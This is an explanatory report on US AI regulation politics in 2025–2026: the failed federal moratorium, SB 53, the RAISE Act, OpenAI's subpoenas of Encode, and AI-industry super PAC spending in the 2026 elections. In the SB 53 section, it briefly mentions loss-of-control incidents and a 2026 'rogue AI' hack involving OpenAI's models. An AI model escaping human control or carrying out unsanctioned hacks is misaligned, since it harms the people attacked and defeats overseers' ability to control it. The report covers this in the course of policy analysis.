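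Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said it would still give technology companies a new shield against lawsuits and regulation. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that she called it "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether.

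The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the preemption provision from the budget bill. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted against it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose, and some of the 99 might have accepted a five-year version a day earlier.

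Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against the moratorium, and its president, Brad Carson, called it a giveaway to big technology companies. Encode ran a coalition of more than 200 organisations against it. These efforts probably helped show senators that the opposition was broad, but it would be hard to name a senator whose vote depended on either group, and neither can claim much of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and Blackburn's and Greene's objections had little to do with the risk of an AI catastrophe.

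### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, this time through the defence bill that Congress treats as essential and passes every year. Trump publicly asked for a single federal standard. State officials from both parties objected again. The bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so a disputed provision could have endangered all of it. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that preemption would not go into the bill and that Republicans would look for another way to enact preemption.

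Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Senate had rejected a version of this financial pressure in July.

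An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, pointed out within days. But a state may change a law to avoid a lawsuit or losing a grant. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The order was not the only cause, because Colorado had already postponed the law once under pressure from local businesses.

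### SB 53

California passed its frontier model law between the two attempts in Congress. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to propose something better. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the earlier bill. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and the state could check those disclosures. Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he expanded it to include these recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Vetoing the expanded bill would have been awkward for Newsom because it followed the advice of his own experts.

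Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally.

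The developer chooses what to put in the framework but must then follow it, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

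The law bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of its disclosure rules, but only if their job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed this limit to late amendments. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, so the limit mainly affects other employees who see a danger that breaks no rule.

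The legislature made several other cuts to satisfy opponents. It lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. It removed mandatory outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower clause. It also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. For example, a developer must report losing control of a model as a loss-of-control incident only if someone dies or is injured.

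That last cut may have mattered soon afterward. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's models and that Wiener called this a mistake.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of care, shutdown requirement or ban on release, and it creates no new liability for harm, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It avoids the problem of immature safety standards by asking companies to describe their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, defends this approach as a way to gather the evidence that stricter rules would need, though one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped lead Newsom's group.

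Anthropic had given SB 1047 only guarded approval, but it endorsed SB 53. It preferred a federal law but said AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. Anthropic already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the bill would require little more of it and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

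### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

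Both came out of a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over the company's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments but was not a party to the case.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the list of nine requests. In several, OpenAI asked whether Musk had helped to found, fund or direct Encode. It also asked for the name of every donor and the amount and date of each donation, all documents about its own governance, and all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said that the request about SB 53 would have covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

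The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received similar demands, though these did not mention SB 53. They had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring but had taken no part in the lawsuit. Johnston said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were then deciding whether to allow the restructuring.

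Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He described subpoenas as routine and said lawyers usually start with broad requests and then negotiate narrower ones. According to Kwon, the deputy was working for a firm that delivers legal papers and had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53.

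Calvin and Johnston called it intimidation. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money. OpenAI did have some reason to ask, because one of Encode's donors, the Future of Life Institute, had received a large gift from Musk in 2015.

The request about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because a bill on safety disclosures had almost nothing to do with Musk's claims. OpenAI also had a direct interest in the bill. It had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's AI code of practice, which might have exempted OpenAI from the main requirements. This does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, but such a broad demand was bound to alarm an organisation as small as Encode. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's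 own head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence for the Musk case. By his account, the criticism was general and not a ruling on Encode's subpoena. Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over nothing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. The period for gathering evidence had closed by October, so it seems no court had to decide whether OpenAI was entitled to the documents. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the story because he did not want the dispute to distract from the bill.

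### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had acted before California's, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill. Bores later ran for Congress. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged lawmakers to withdraw the bill, which kept the strongest part of SB 1047, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

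In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in their next session. In December 2025, about a week after Trump's executive order, Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to replace most of the RAISE Act's text with language from SB 53.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after Hochul's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
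| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The sponsors kept the shorter reporting deadline and gained a new state office that oversees the law and with which large developers must register. The public will not see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The rewrite spared the companies the ban on release and most of the threatened fines. It also weakened their case for preemption, because the two states now had nearly the same definitions and disclosure rules without action by Congress.

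As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a preemption law. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the leading House bill, wants the bill to leave stricter state laws in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

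## Super PACs for and against AI regulation

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025. In late August, the venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that would support friendly candidates and oppose hostile ones, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (2025). They copied the method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz.

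### The Fairshake method

Fairshake first collected far more money than it needed for any one race. It then spent heavily against a few critics of the crypto industry and spent smaller amounts to help allies and possible allies in both parties (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California. Crypto groups spent $40.1 million on the Ohio race in which Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit for his defeat. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway, but the threat of such spending works as long as other politicians believe that the money defeated him.

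Spending in support of candidates was less risky. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to the exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, and 82 percent of them already had at least a 75 percent chance of winning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Molly White also runs Tech Influence Watch, which tracks election spending by the crypto and AI industries. Money for a near-certain winner can't change the result, but it may earn the winner's goodwill, and it raises the donor's win rate. Fairshake claimed that 91 percent of its candidates won in 2024.

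Its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Most voters had no strong views on it, so advertisements about a candidate's character or party loyalty were more persuasive.

Super PACs that help both parties can annoy donors who belong to one. Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, gave Fairshake $500,000 and then broke with it in 2024. Fairshake had bought $12 million of advertisements for Brown's opponent just before Conway was due to discuss crypto legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. Moore (2025) recounted the split in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* because Conway had just joined Andreessen Horowitz again, this time in supporting Leading the Future.

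### Leading the Future

The launch announcement, published in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Conway, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. OpenAI itself was not on the list. Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, ran the network. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm. Vlasto had worked for Schumer and for former New York governor Andrew Cuomo, and was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

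Leading the Future chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as its first states. It said it would oppose policies that slowed innovation or helped China overtake the United States, and politicians who supported them. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that it also favoured "sensible guardrails". Its most specific demand was a national framework for AI, which NOTUS called the industry's euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own laws.

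Leading the Future has one affiliated super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The network followed Fairshake closely when American Mission supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open House seat in Texas. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called him a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to defeat China but never mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. As of February 2026, most of the network's advertisements did not mention AI, according to Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

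Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot that promotes federal rules in place of state ones, was responsible for advertisements about AI. A person familiar with its plans told Axios that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between October 2025 and spring 2026 (*AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). According to NOTUS, the group may praise or criticise a candidate by name, and as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised.

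This arrangement is one reason the press has given three very different figures for the network's money in 2025. The "more than $100 million" in the launch announcement was money that donors had committed, not paid. By January 2026 the network was saying it had raised $125 million, a figure that includes its nonprofits. The third figure, $50.8 million, appears in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) and comes from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, which cover only the super PACs.

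The filings also show that four people gave nearly all of the main super PAC's $50.3 million. The two Brockmans, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, and all other donors together gave about $300,000. Conway and a Lonsdale company gave another $750,000 directly to the two party affiliates.

That leaves a gap of about $74 million between what the network said it had raised and what it reported. The nonprofits may have received some of it, but part had probably been promised and not yet paid. The network said it still had $70 million at the end of the year, and its super PACs held $49.6 million of this, so the nonprofits had only about $20 million. If donors had given them the whole $74 million, they would have had to spend more than $50 million in four months. In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million in total, according to Axios' *AI influence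 network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That was only about $15 million above the January figure, yet the main super PAC alone had received $25 million since January, so the $125 million seems to have included some of that money before it arrived.

The super PACs' filings may not show everything. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's article, reported that the network had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

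Meta set up its own super PACs. In August 2025, within a day of Leading the Future's launch, it announced one for California, where the legislature was about to pass SB 53. The group is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, according to a Particle News summary. Meta promised it tens of millions of dollars to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of technology. By February 2026, Meta planned to spend $65 million through its super PACs, more than Leading the Future's super PACs had reported raising in 2025. Companies worried about state laws have good reason to spend on state legislative campaigns, which cost much less than congressional ones.

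### Public First

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Its structure resembles Leading the Future's, with a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the bipartisan Public First PAC. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

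Public First Action's largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as election money, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in its July announcement that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate.

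The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can spend more of its other money on elections if Anthropic pays for its educational work. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who supplied that money. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, had already complained in the spring that the source of the super PACs' money was undisclosed.

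Anthropic's staff can give without this restriction. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. In April 2026 Anthropic also formed an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Each employee can give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, and it can donate directly to candidates.

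Critics of money in politics regard Public First as another arm of the AI industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, their executives and their investors, including Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The center argued that a few companies with a large financial interest in the rules were crowding out everyone else's concerns, including job losses and environmental damage.

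Anthropic (2026) had answered part of this in February, writing that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also wrote that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that the rules would not hold back small competitors. Carson has pointed to gifts from employees of rival companies, according to an article on Ted Lieu's House website.

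The claim about scrutiny is fairly convincing. In July Anthropic called for governments to be able, eventually, to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That power would go far beyond SB 53 and could be used to block Anthropic's own products. The company could still gain, because rivals that had spent less on safety would have to catch up. But neither reply addresses the center's main complaint, which was about who gets heard. A company with $20 million to spend can make itself heard much more easily than a citizen without it, even if the company is sincere.

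The two networks also disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards, including protections for children online. They differ most on state laws. Leading the Future wants a national standard to override them, while Anthropic wants to keep them unless Congress passes something stronger.

### Alex Bores's campaign

On 17 November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The seat is safely Democratic, so the winner of the June primary would almost certainly win the general election. Moffatt and Vlasto accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold the country back in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*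 (2025).

The network announced that it opposed Bores because of an AI safety law, which let him campaign as the man the AI industry feared, an advantage that Fairshake's targets had lacked. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a critic of the large technology companies, said the same day that the attack strengthened his reputation. Common Dreams quoted Bores as saying that the donors were "telling on themselves" if they were scared of regulators who understood their business.

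Leading the Future had spent $2.2 million against him by mid-March, according to ABC News, and more than $8.1 million by the end. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), though Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for both networks implies a little over $13 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026), using White's tracker, put the total from three AI groups supporting him at nearly $19 million. Using that last figure, AI super PACs on both sides spent about $27 million on the primary, a third of their spending on Congress in 2026.

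Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, even though Bores's supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents there by more than two to one. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted for Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network spent $8 million without gaining an obvious ally. It is also unclear whether its advertisements caused Bores's defeat, because the field was crowded and nobody knows how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

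Before the vote, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Bores lost, but the race still sent other legislators a different message from the one Fairshake had sent in Ohio, because a politician who writes an AI safety law now knows that it may bring $19 million in help as well as $8 million in attacks.

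Bores told Sledge that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. He had an interest in saying so, but the networks' later behaviour gives his claim some support.

### The November 2026 elections

Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its two party affiliates. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the super PAC networks had realised how unpopular AI was becoming.

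AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). That figure comes from FEC filings up to 3 November. It excludes nonprofits' issue advertisements and state elections, such as the race for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future funded a group supporting Byron Donalds (WYSU, 2026). Higher published totals, of up to $110 million, probably include some of the excluded spending, although their exact basis is unclear.

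The candidates whom the AI and crypto groups supported in safe seats won, as they would have without help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that most of the two industries' money in contested seats went to losing candidates. The crypto industry spent $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. That sum dominates the combined figures, so individual races are a better guide to how the AI groups did.

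Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. It spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district, who lost. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Most Republicans supported by either camp lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cited.

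Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future can cite Bores's defeat and its winners in safe seats, who may well remember the help when they vote on AI bills. Those wins are very weak evidence that its money persuades voters. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

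Public First's claim is also too strong, because the voters were angry about data centres. On the same day they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Andrews had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited this anger with helping Democrats win control of Congress. People who oppose a data centre near their homes mostly worry about the environment and their quality of life, and may have no opinion on safety reports for frontier models. Democrats also won Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent less than $200,000 apiece, so the party would probably have gained ground whatever the two networks did.
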